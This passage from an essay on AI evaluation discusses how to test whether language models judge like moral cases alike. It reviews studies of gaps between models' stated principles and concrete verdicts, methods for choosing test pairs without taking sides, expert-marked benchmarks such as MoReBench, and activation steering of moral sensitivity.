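If the model condemns him for letting his sister down but excuses him for letting his colleague down, the second verdict conflicts with the model's principle. The tester doesn't need an opinion about whether promises to sisters count for more. That difference isn't part of the principle, so the judgment about whether it matters seems to be the model's own.

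Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tried this on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used new conversations because a model that can still see its principle tends to bring its later answers into line with it. They asked 23 general questions, each worded in ten ways, and followed every question with several concrete cases. Their simplest measure of the mismatch is

*D* = |Pr(*A* in the cases) − Pr(*A* in general)|

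where *A* is the principle the model usually endorses. A model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings and follows it in half of the cases scores 0.4. On average, GPT-4.1 scored 0.37 and Gemini 0.36, on topics that ranged from moral dilemmas to investing and dating.

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two. The researchers recorded the second choice as a deviation from the model's utilitarian principle. But "utilitarian" was their summary of the model's first answer, and someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two. The model had also agreed only that the sacrifice was acceptable, not that it was required, so refusing to swerve at all would have been consistent too. The model's explanation is stronger evidence of inconsistency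 than its choice, because the reason it gave, that the car should not deliberately target new victims, would also rule out hitting the one pedestrian.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They argue that the concrete cases were as hypothetical as the general question, since no model was really steering a car. The objection matters if we want to know how a model will behave, but less if we only want to know how it judges.

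### Three questions from one school

*Incoherent by Design?*, a paper from August 2026, uses three schools of thought that the experimenters chose, rather than principles they asked the models for. The three are utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). The experimenters also wrote four situations. In one, you comfort your dying mother, who has dementia, by telling her that her dead husband is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a hospital that can fund either palliative care for ten children or a clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and a remorseful employee who is due for dismissal.

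For each situation and school, the experimenters wrote three questions in the language of that school without naming it. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into statements of formal logic. The experimenters then compared the three answers in each set with one another, which made nine pairs for each situation and school.

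| Conflicting pairs out of nine | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital programmes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That highest rate is from the top left corner, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all 108 pairs, 19 conflicted, or 18%.

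The experimenters themselves decided that the three questions in each set represented the same school. The first deontological question about the mother contains the objection that lying violates "the universal duty to always tell the truth." The second contains the objection that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In both, the model is asked "Is this morally correct?", but "this" is the lie in the first question and the truth in the second. The paper classes both as deontological because both are about rules and duties. Kant, who thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, would have rejected the second objection. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who thought that one duty can outweigh another, could have accepted it, so there is no single deontological answer for the models to be consistent with. In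 one of the deontological questions about the hospital case, your highest duty is "simply to count the lives and save the 50 adults," which most philosophers would call utilitarian.

Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. GPT-OSS-20B defended the lie in all three of its deontological answers about the mother, yet the paper counts two of the three pairs as conflicting. In one of Llama's answers, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another it depends on weighing honesty against harm and on the long-term effects. The paper treats this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean exactly the same thing, but two people who gave these answers would hardly notice that they disagreed. The experimenters acknowledge that they matched questions to schools only approximately and that the translation into logic can lose nuance.

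### Endorsed values and concrete verdicts

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues let the models state their own values by answering two questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people. One asks how much considerations like fairness, loyalty and purity matter to right and wrong. The other describes 68 concrete violations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asks how wrong each one is. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long out of date, each completed both questionnaires up to 200 times.

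Within each questionnaire, the models' answers about a given value were mostly about as consistent with one another as people's are. But the models' abstract values hardly predicted their verdicts. For most kinds of violation, the abstract ratings explained less than 8% of the variation in the verdicts, and at best about 10%, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

Correlations across runs of one model are harder to interpret than correlations across people. People differ in how much they care about fairness, so a researcher can check whether those who care more also judge cheats more harshly. Two hundred runs of one model differ largely by chance. A model that always rated fairness as very important and cheating as very wrong, with a little random variation in both, would show no correlation between the two ratings, but that would not make it hypocritical. Nunes and colleagues could reply that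 the answers within a questionnaire were consistent with one another, so the runs must have differed in some stable way. But the model may just tend to continue a list with high numbers once it has started with them.

They also had to decide which violations belong to which value. They illustrate hypocrisy with a man who says that only equal opportunity and merit matter but opposes inheritance taxes. In a footnote, they admit that one could justify inheritance in other ways.

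Later studies have found similar gaps in people as well as models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or achievement. The values that ten models endorsed on a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ones they chose in these situations. Among 47 people the correlation was not much higher, at 0.41. A low correlation need not be a fault in either, since someone who prizes adventure above security can still advise a stranger with three children to keep his job.

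Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking about each situation separately. They first had the model mark which of ten values the advice should encourage or discourage in that situation, and later had it give the advice. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on how well their advice matched the values they had marked, where a perfect match scores 1 and random guessing about 0.3. When the models had to reason in four steps before advising, three did slightly worse and Gemini 3 Flash did better. This method comes closer to letting the model make the relevance judgment, since the model marks what matters in the same case it has to judge. But somebody still has to work out which values a piece of advice encourages. Rakshit and colleagues used two other OpenAI models for this, and their labels agreed with those of human annotators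 well above chance but far from completely.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the tester allows, so a tester could report the same model as fairly principled or as hypocritical. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, first in the abstract and then through their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences remained. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, many gave them so often that there was little left to rank, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

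### Principles made to fit

A model can pass a test against its own principles by giving principles too vague to imply a verdict, or by fitting them to its verdicts afterwards. "Treat everyone involved with respect" is too vague, since it is compatible with both condemning and excusing the man who went to the concert. A fitted principle might be that promises to relatives are binding but promises to colleagues may be broken for a good concert. Some principle like this fits any list of verdicts on cases that differ in their general features, because one can describe each condemned case in general terms and join the descriptions with "or." The resulting principle names no particular person, so it is universalizable, and it conflicts with none of the verdicts.

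The tester can prevent this by asking for the principle first, but a principle stated in advance can still be monstrous. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare imagines using forged papers to convince a Nazi that he and his wife are children of Jews. Hare thought most Nazis would then find they could not accept their own principle, but a fanatic would stand by it and ask to be sent to the camp with his family. Hare took some comfort in thinking that such fanatics are rare. A fanatic like this would get a perfect score on a test against his own principles, while a Nazi who spared his Jewish neighbours would score lower for sparing them.

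A model can also avoid being found inconsistent by interpreting its principle broadly. The tester could have the model determine whether a case falls under the principle, so that she doesn't have to make the sort of interpretation that Gu and colleagues had to make. But the model's answer might then be that missing the concert would have harmed the man seriously. If she overrules that answer, she is judging for herself what counts as serious harm.

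The obvious remedy, banning tailored principles, requires a standard for good ones. Using simplicity as the standard favours some theories before the test begins. A utilitarian can state her whole morality in one sentence, whereas Ross listed seven basic duties with no fixed order of priority. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. "Never murder" is short only because the word "murder" already excludes killing in self-defence.

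A principle's generality is no better a guide to whether it was made up as an excuse. "Surgeons must not operate without consent" applies to very few people, but nobody thinks it was made up to excuse anyone. *Particularists* such as Dancy even deny that morality needs general principles, because they accept holism about reasons. A particularist asked when breaking a promise is wrong could only say that it depends. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it declined to take a side on 84% of their general questions. They attributed the model's neutrality to a shallow strategy for avoiding criticism. They may be right, but Dancy might have given the same answers because he thinks what is right depends on the case.

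A better test is to fix the principle in advance and ask readers who haven't seen the model's verdicts to predict them from it. If the readers predict most verdicts correctly, users can learn something about the model from the principle, even if it is long or false. This test rules out the vague principle about respect. It still favours people who believe in principles, so a tester who wants to be fair to particularists should exempt a model that offers no principle instead of failing it.

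### Why failing is informative

Suppose a model says that lying is always wrong, and then advises you to tell your mother, falsely, that her husband is at the grocery store. This advice contradicts the model's own principle. Kantians and utilitarians can agree on that, though they disagree about whether the lie is wrong, because "always" leaves no room for interpretation. If the model contradicts itself on several tries, chance is also an unlikely explanation. A clear failure is therefore good evidence of a fault, even though passing the test proves little.

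The failure doesn't show whether the principle or the verdict is mistaken. Many people would keep the advice and give up the principle. Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and judgments to each other *reflective equilibrium*. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives Rawls's example of majority rule, which may seem just until we notice that it would let a majority take away freedom of conscience. A developer who trained the model to obey its stated principle might therefore make its advice worse. Getting the model to obey may also be difficult. When Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own rankings of values as instructions before the dilemmas, the models' choices often matched those rankings less well, and this happened with every Claude model they tried.

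### Letting the model answer back

In real arguments, someone accused of inconsistency gets a chance to reply. In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this kind of exchange *moral consistency reasoning*. One person points out that the other has judged two similar concrete cases in opposite ways. The other can then revise one of the verdicts or point out a morally relevant difference between the cases. Neither has to state a general principle. Campbell and Kumar argue that such exchanges regularly change people's moral feelings as well as their opinions, and that the changes can be justified.

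Suppose Dana condemns a colleague who claimed £6 for a taxi he never took, but sees nothing wrong with taking home £6 worth of the firm's printer paper. A friend asks what the difference is. Dana might decide that taking the paper was wrong too, or that she was too hard on her colleague. Or she might reply that he lied and she didn't. Her friend can then ask about someone who takes £6 from the petty cash without lying to anyone. If Dana condemns that as well, lying can't be the whole difference.

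An ordinary like-cases test would have marked Dana's first two verdicts as a flip and ended there. To give a model the same chance as Dana, a tester could present the two cases in separate conversations, several times each. If the verdicts consistently differ, she could then show the model both cases and both verdicts in a new conversation, and ask it either to change a verdict or to name a difference between the cases that justifies the two verdicts.

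She can grade the named difference without deciding whether it matters morally. First, it must be a real difference between the two cases. In an example from Gu and colleagues that fails this check, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner for Peter and then for Kate, who were equally attractive and earned the same. It chose looks over income for Peter and income over looks for Kate. Its explanation for the second choice was that people want a partner similar to themselves. That can't explain the change, because Peter and Kate differed only in sex.

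The difference should also predict the model's verdicts on new cases, in conversations that don't include its earlier answers. If the model gave Dana's reason, the tester could write 20 new pairs close to the original. In ten pairs, only one person lies and everything else is the same, so the verdicts should differ. In the other ten, both people lie or neither does, and only the kind of expense changes, so the verdicts should match. If 18 of the 20 pairs come out as predicted, the reason fits the model's verdicts. If the verdicts differ in only three of the first ten pairs and in eight of the second ten, only five pairs come out as predicted, and lying had little to do with the original verdicts.

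Many models would probably do badly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software systems, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. From earlier choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one its weights implied was decisive only 61% of the time. The choices were not moral ones. The models almost never named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their reasons were plausible but often not the ones that best explained their choices.

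The new cases should not draw attention to the difference the tester is checking. If the tester writes that someone "dishonestly" claimed a taxi fare, she points out a morally relevant feature that the model should have to notice itself. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues found that several models did worse than people when the morally relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant details.

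If the model revises a verdict, it may only be giving in to the challenge. The tester can check for this by also challenging verdicts that differ for a very good reason. A model that condemns the husband's lie about his drinking and excuses the lie about the surprise party should stand by both verdicts. If it withdraws either one as soon as the tester challenges it, she has little reason to trust its other revisions.

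A model could still pass with an absurd reason. If its stated reason is that false claims are wrong only on Mondays, and its verdicts on all 20 new pairs fit that reason, it gets a perfect score. The tester can reject the reason, which requires a very safe moral judgment of her own, or publish it next to the score so that readers can reject it themselves.

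## Ways to choose test pairs without taking sides

A tester has to make her own moral judgment to reject the excuse about Mondays, but nobody would dispute that judgment. She could try to build a whole test from similarly undisputed judgments.

### Differences that no serious theory counts

A test designer can list the moral theories she takes seriously, go through the differences she might introduce between the two cases in a pair, and drop every difference that at least one of the theories treats as relevant.

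| Difference | Keep it? | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, layout, the weekday of a lie | yes | nobody |
| Order of two reasons in one message | yes | nobody, if the user says the order means nothing |
| Race, for a dose of medicine | yes | almost nobody |
| Sex, for a dose of medicine | just about | someone who strictly maximises life-years |
| Acting or allowing | no | followers of Foot, Quinn or Kamm |
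| Distance | no | followers of Kamm |
| Age | no | defenders of fair innings or life-years |
| Species | no | followers of Cohen or Williams |

If a model repeatedly changes its verdict between the two cases in one of the remaining pairs, it has made a mistake whichever theory on her list is right, so followers of Singer and of Kamm can interpret the score in the same way.

Some models fail the remaining pairs, even though these may look too easy to be worth testing. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before unrelated moral choices. Some of the choices had a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring him. On those choices, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, over 30 percentage points less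 likely on average to follow the moral rule at stake. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any story at all, since the largest average drop relative to neutral stories was only somewhat over 10 points. Either way, no moral theory treats an earlier bad smell as a reason to ignore an injured man. Much as this proposal recommends, the researchers had removed very upsetting stories, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from ordinary duties.

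The drawback is that the tester learns nothing about how a model treats the differences she dropped. It could be haphazard about distance, age and the distinction between acting and allowing and still get a perfect score, though many hard moral questions depend on these.

A test designer also has to decide which moral theories to take seriously, and she might ask philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey sent to 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 completed it. Two of the questions were about runaway trolleys.

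| What ought one to do? | Intervene | Don't | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley away from five people and onto one | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Push a man off a bridge to save the five | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |

A tester might treat the difference between turning and pushing as irrelevant, and so expect the same answer to both questions. At most 22.0% of the philosophers can have favoured intervening both times, and at most 13.3% can have opposed it both times, so no more than about 35% gave the same definite answer to both. Some of the others were undecided, but if so few philosophers would clearly pass the test, the tester has probably taken a side.

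She can't use the survey to decide where to draw the line, however. Refusing to turn the trolley counts as a serious view if the threshold is 10% of philosophers, but not if it is 15%. Opinion also changes over time. Among people who answered both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, the lead for turning the trolley shrank by about 12 points in eleven years, the largest shift on any shared question. Bourget and Chalmers report it as 5.9 points because, for a question with two options, their measure is half the change in the gap between the options.

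Choosing by popularity among philosophers would not eliminate any of the main moral theories. Virtue ethics attracted 37.0% of respondents, deontology 32.1% and consequentialism 30.6%, with some accepting more than one. Of those who answered a further question, 33.7% favoured particularism over the view that morality rests on general principles. If particularism is a serious option, the tester can't declare a difference irrelevant in all cases and has to check it in every pair. The survey also reflects a particular academic community. Four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that they included no questions from non-Western traditions.

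In practice, the choice of theories matters less than this suggests, because leaving out a good theory is worse than including a foolish one. If the tester includes a foolish theory, she loses some pairs, but if she leaves out a good one, she marks its followers' considered verdicts as errors. She should therefore include any view that somebody has defended with care and exclude arbitrary ones, such as the view that lies are worse on certain days of the week.

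### One set of answers, several lists

The tester can also keep the disputed pairs, score the same answers under several relevance lists, and publish all the scores. In the example of 200 pairs from the beginning, 40 differ in a way that one theory counts as decisive. One model follows that theory and flips on exactly those 40. Another model also flips on 40 pairs, but for no reason, and 32 of them are undisputed.

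| Model | Score on the 160 undisputed pairs | Score on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory | 100% | 80% |
| Flips for no reason | 80% | 80% |

The score on the undisputed pairs tells these models apart, and it costs nothing extra, since the tester already has the answers.

There are too many possible lists. Ten debatable features allow 1,023 ways to treat at least one as irrelevant, and a company could quote whichever score made its model look best. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is also hard to interpret. In the eight-case example, Model A scores between 50% and 100% depending on the list, while Model B scores 75% on all seven lists, even though B is sensitive to more of the features.

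A tester can reduce the problem by choosing a few lists in advance and tying each to a view that somebody holds. She still has to decide which views to include, but that is a smaller problem. If she publishes the models' verdicts as well as the scores, a philosopher whose theory she overlooked can calculate the missing score.

He may still find a list too crude to represent his theory. Putting distance on the list excuses every flip on distance, including the kind Kamm would reject, so the scores should also account for the direction of each flip.

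This method differs from asking a model to reason within a named theory, as part of *MoReBench* (2025) does. *MoReBench* is a large test of moral reasoning from the company Scale AI and several universities. In 150 of its scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, the model has to reason as, say, a Kantian, and is marked against criteria that experts wrote for that theory. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 56.7% on contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people.

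These marks measure how well a model can argue for a theory on request. A model could argue well for all five theories and still give haphazard verdicts of its own. Each theory also had its own scenarios and criteria, so the Kantian criteria may simply have been easier to meet. The researchers instead take the differences in marks as a sign that models favor certain theories.

### Features marked by experts

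A tester who doubts her own judgment could have experts mark the relevant features of each case before any model sees it. The main part of *MoReBench* comes close to this. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios, 23,018 in all. They weighted each criterion from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to 3, for something essential. A second expert then reviewed each set.

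In one scenario, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help could hurt them in an important tournament. In *MoReBench*, a summary on Scale's website, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) fault Gemini 2.5 Pro for identifying the harm to learning without weighing it in its answer. GPT-5-mini did better by setting out the trade-off.

The experts fixed their criteria in advance, so nobody could adjust them to suit a favourite model, and readers can inspect them. The criteria are also meant not to favour any particular conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two groups of arguments scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55.

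The two groups' averages would have been close even if the criteria strongly favoured one conclusion in every scenario. The researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random, and the second group argued for the opposite ones, so each group would have defended the favoured conclusion about half the time. The researchers would have to compare the two arguments within each scenario to find such a bias.

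Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, raise a different worry about prepared cases. Whoever writes a short moral story has usually left out everything that doesn't matter, and so has done much of the model's work for it. Their study, first released in 2025, asked models and people to do five things with each case:

- identify the morally relevant features
- say how important each one is
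- give the moral reason why it matters
- combine the reasons into an overall judgment
- say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 published cases and six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the survey site Prolific, 590 people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task. Four of the six models did better than the ordinary people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse at any of the five tasks.

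For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. In the rewritten stories, irrelevant details surrounded the relevant facts. Three models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. The researchers estimated that raters would prefer the features Claude identified to those an ordinary person identified 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

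Familiarity could explain part of the reversal, because the published cases may have been in the models' training data and the new ones were not. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. That raised the human standard in both experiments, though it doesn't explain why the models fell. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison, which is weaker agreement than it sounds because eight or nine raters choosing at random would have averaged about 64%.

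One independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12 of the rewritten stories, but nobody in this study marked the relevant features in advance. Several hundred members of the public made most of the relevance judgments after the answers were written, by deciding for themselves which answer had "best identified the morally salient features."

Professional philosophers also answered the second set of cases, and the raters judged their answers no better than ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophical training may not help people notice what matters, or the raters may not have recognised that it did. The experiment can't show which explanation is true, though a tester who relies on experts would want to know.

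The main objection to experts, however, is that they disagree, and a small panel can hide their disagreement. If 13.3% of philosophers would refuse to turn the trolley, a panel of three drawn at random has about a 65% chance of including none of them (0.867³). The panelists would then all agree that refusing is not a reasonable option, and the tester would see no sign of a dispute. With 20 members, the chance falls to about 6%. A tester should therefore use a large panel with known disagreements, publish how its members split, and report the disputed pairs separately.

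*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of a human standard. That would avoid having to choose a panel. But if one condition is that a model must judge like cases alike, someone still has to decide which cases are alike.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

A model that condemns everything never flips, so it gets 100% on any of the relevance lists. To prevent this, the tester can write three versions of each case: the original *c*, a version *c*′ with an irrelevant change, and a version *c*″ with a change that should alter the verdict. The model passes if

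*v*(*c*) = *v*(*c*′) and *v*(*c*) ≠ *v*(*c*″)

The model that condemns everything now scores 0%. A model that answers by tossing a coin passes 25% of the time, compared with 50% on ordinary pairs.

The tester now needs a second, more demanding relevance judgment. She can call a change irrelevant if she knows that it carries no weight, but to require a different verdict she has to know that it outweighs everything else in the case. The armed guards in Tennant and colleagues' resort conversation were relevant, but not a good enough reason to drop the matter. How much a change weighs also depends on the rest of the story. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states, in summarising the plan for testing moral competence that Joshua May co-wrote, that competence depends on many interacting considerations.

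The second judgment can also make the test less neutral by introducing an answer key. Suppose the test pairs the husband's lie about his drinking with a lie that protects a surprise party. If the test requires only that the verdict change, a model can pass by excusing the first lie and condemning the second, which is absurd. The tester will therefore want to require a milder verdict on the second lie. But if "wrong" and "permissible" are the only possible verdicts, a model can then pass only by condemning the first lie and excusing the second. Those required verdicts are an answer key, and a strict Kantian who condemns both lies fails.

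She can avoid this by asking for ratings from 0 (perfectly fine) to 10 (terribly wrong) and requiring only that the party lie get the lower rating. The Kantian passes with 9 and 7, and a more easygoing judge passes with 4 and 0. She still relies on the moral premise that the party lie is less wrong, but she no longer has to say where the line between right and wrong falls.

She can also choose changes that every serious theory treats as important, such as whether a patient agreed to an operation or refused it. This applies the first proposal to relevant differences. It would expose a model that ignores all relevant differences, but not one that responds to consent and misses subtler ones.

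The later test by Kilov and colleagues includes an even safer control. They compared the considerations a model listed for a story before and after they added irrelevant material, and they also measured how similar each model's lists were for pairs of unrelated stories. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the lists for unrelated stories averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while the lists for altered versions of the same story averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. If a model gave the same generic list for every story, both averages would be 1. This control requires only the judgment that two stories picked at random usually raise different moral issues, which hardly anyone would deny, but it can't show whether a model responds properly to any one feature.

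### Turning sensitivity up and down

Developers may soon be able to set, as well as measure, how strongly a model responds to a feature. Sauter and Schirmer, whose dilemmas replaced strangers with family members, tried setting it in March 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

At each stage of processing a prompt, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at one stage for an original dilemma and for its altered version, and subtracted the first from the second. They averaged the differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the alteration had made the model readier to break a moral rule. The result, *s*, is a direction in the model's internal activity that roughly corresponds to being moved by that feature. They then added some amount of it while the model was answering:

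*h*_new = *h* + *α* × *s*

Here *h* is the original list of numbers and *α* is the strength, from −5 to 5. The result was rescaled to keep its overall size the same. On 32 new dilemmas, positive values made the model respond more strongly to the altered feature. Negative values reduced the response to zero and, when large enough, reversed it. The model's scores fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and ethics.

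The researchers calculated separate directions for closeness, vivid suffering and the benefits of breaking the rule, so a developer would have to choose three settings. They suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but they don't say what level is right.

A developer could copy people by adjusting *α* until the model's responses shifted by the same amounts as theirs. In the researchers' survey, vivid suffering shifted people's responses by 10.5 points and stated benefits by 8.3, both less than closeness did. But people may be too partial to their families, or not partial enough. Even when the average shifts match, they can also occur in different dilemmas. Across the survey's 20 dilemmas, the correlation between people's responses to closeness and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was only 0.09.

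A consistency score won't settle how much shift is right either, because a tester who thinks closeness is irrelevant will want none, while one who believes in special obligations will want some. For a narrow product such as the legal assistant, the law or the employer's rules may answer the question, but a general adviser has no such rules.

A developer could at least use safe test pairs to reject any value of *α* at which the model's judgments start to depend on the day of the week or stop depending on consent. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes, so nobody knows whether increasing one kind of sensitivity also makes the model respond to irrelevant details. A wide range of values between the rejected ones would probably pass, and choosing among them would be a moral decision.

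Raising *α* pushes the model towards breaking rules, because the researchers gave no weight to dilemmas in which the added context made the model keep the rule more firmly. But closeness can also be a reason to keep a rule, for instance when you have made a promise to your sister, so it would be misleading to treat *α* as a measure of attentiveness.

### How much a single judgment assumes

Critics complain that like-cases tests contain moral premises. Defenders have a good general reply, which is that a relevance judgment assumes far less than a moral theory does. A moral theory has to cover promises, wars and organ transplants, whereas the weekday pair requires only the claim that the day of the week makes no moral difference to the husband's lie. People can accept that claim for different reasons, a utilitarian because the day makes nobody better or worse off, and a Kantian because it doesn't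 change what the husband is doing or why.

This reply works only when people on every side of the relevant disputes accept the judgment. Even a judgment that covers very little can be the thing they disagree about. For example, the claim that it never matters in itself whether someone acts or allows something to happen leaves open what makes a life go well and when promises bind, but Foot's followers have to reject it. A tester can sometimes avoid this problem by claiming less, for instance only that Smith and Jones behaved equally badly.

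Some of the judgments behind a score over 200 pairs will probably be mistaken. If two are wrong for unrelated reasons, they can change a model's score by at most one percentage point. But if 40 depend on the same disputed feature, as in the earlier example, a model that follows the theory those judgments reject will lose credit on all 40, or 20 percentage points.
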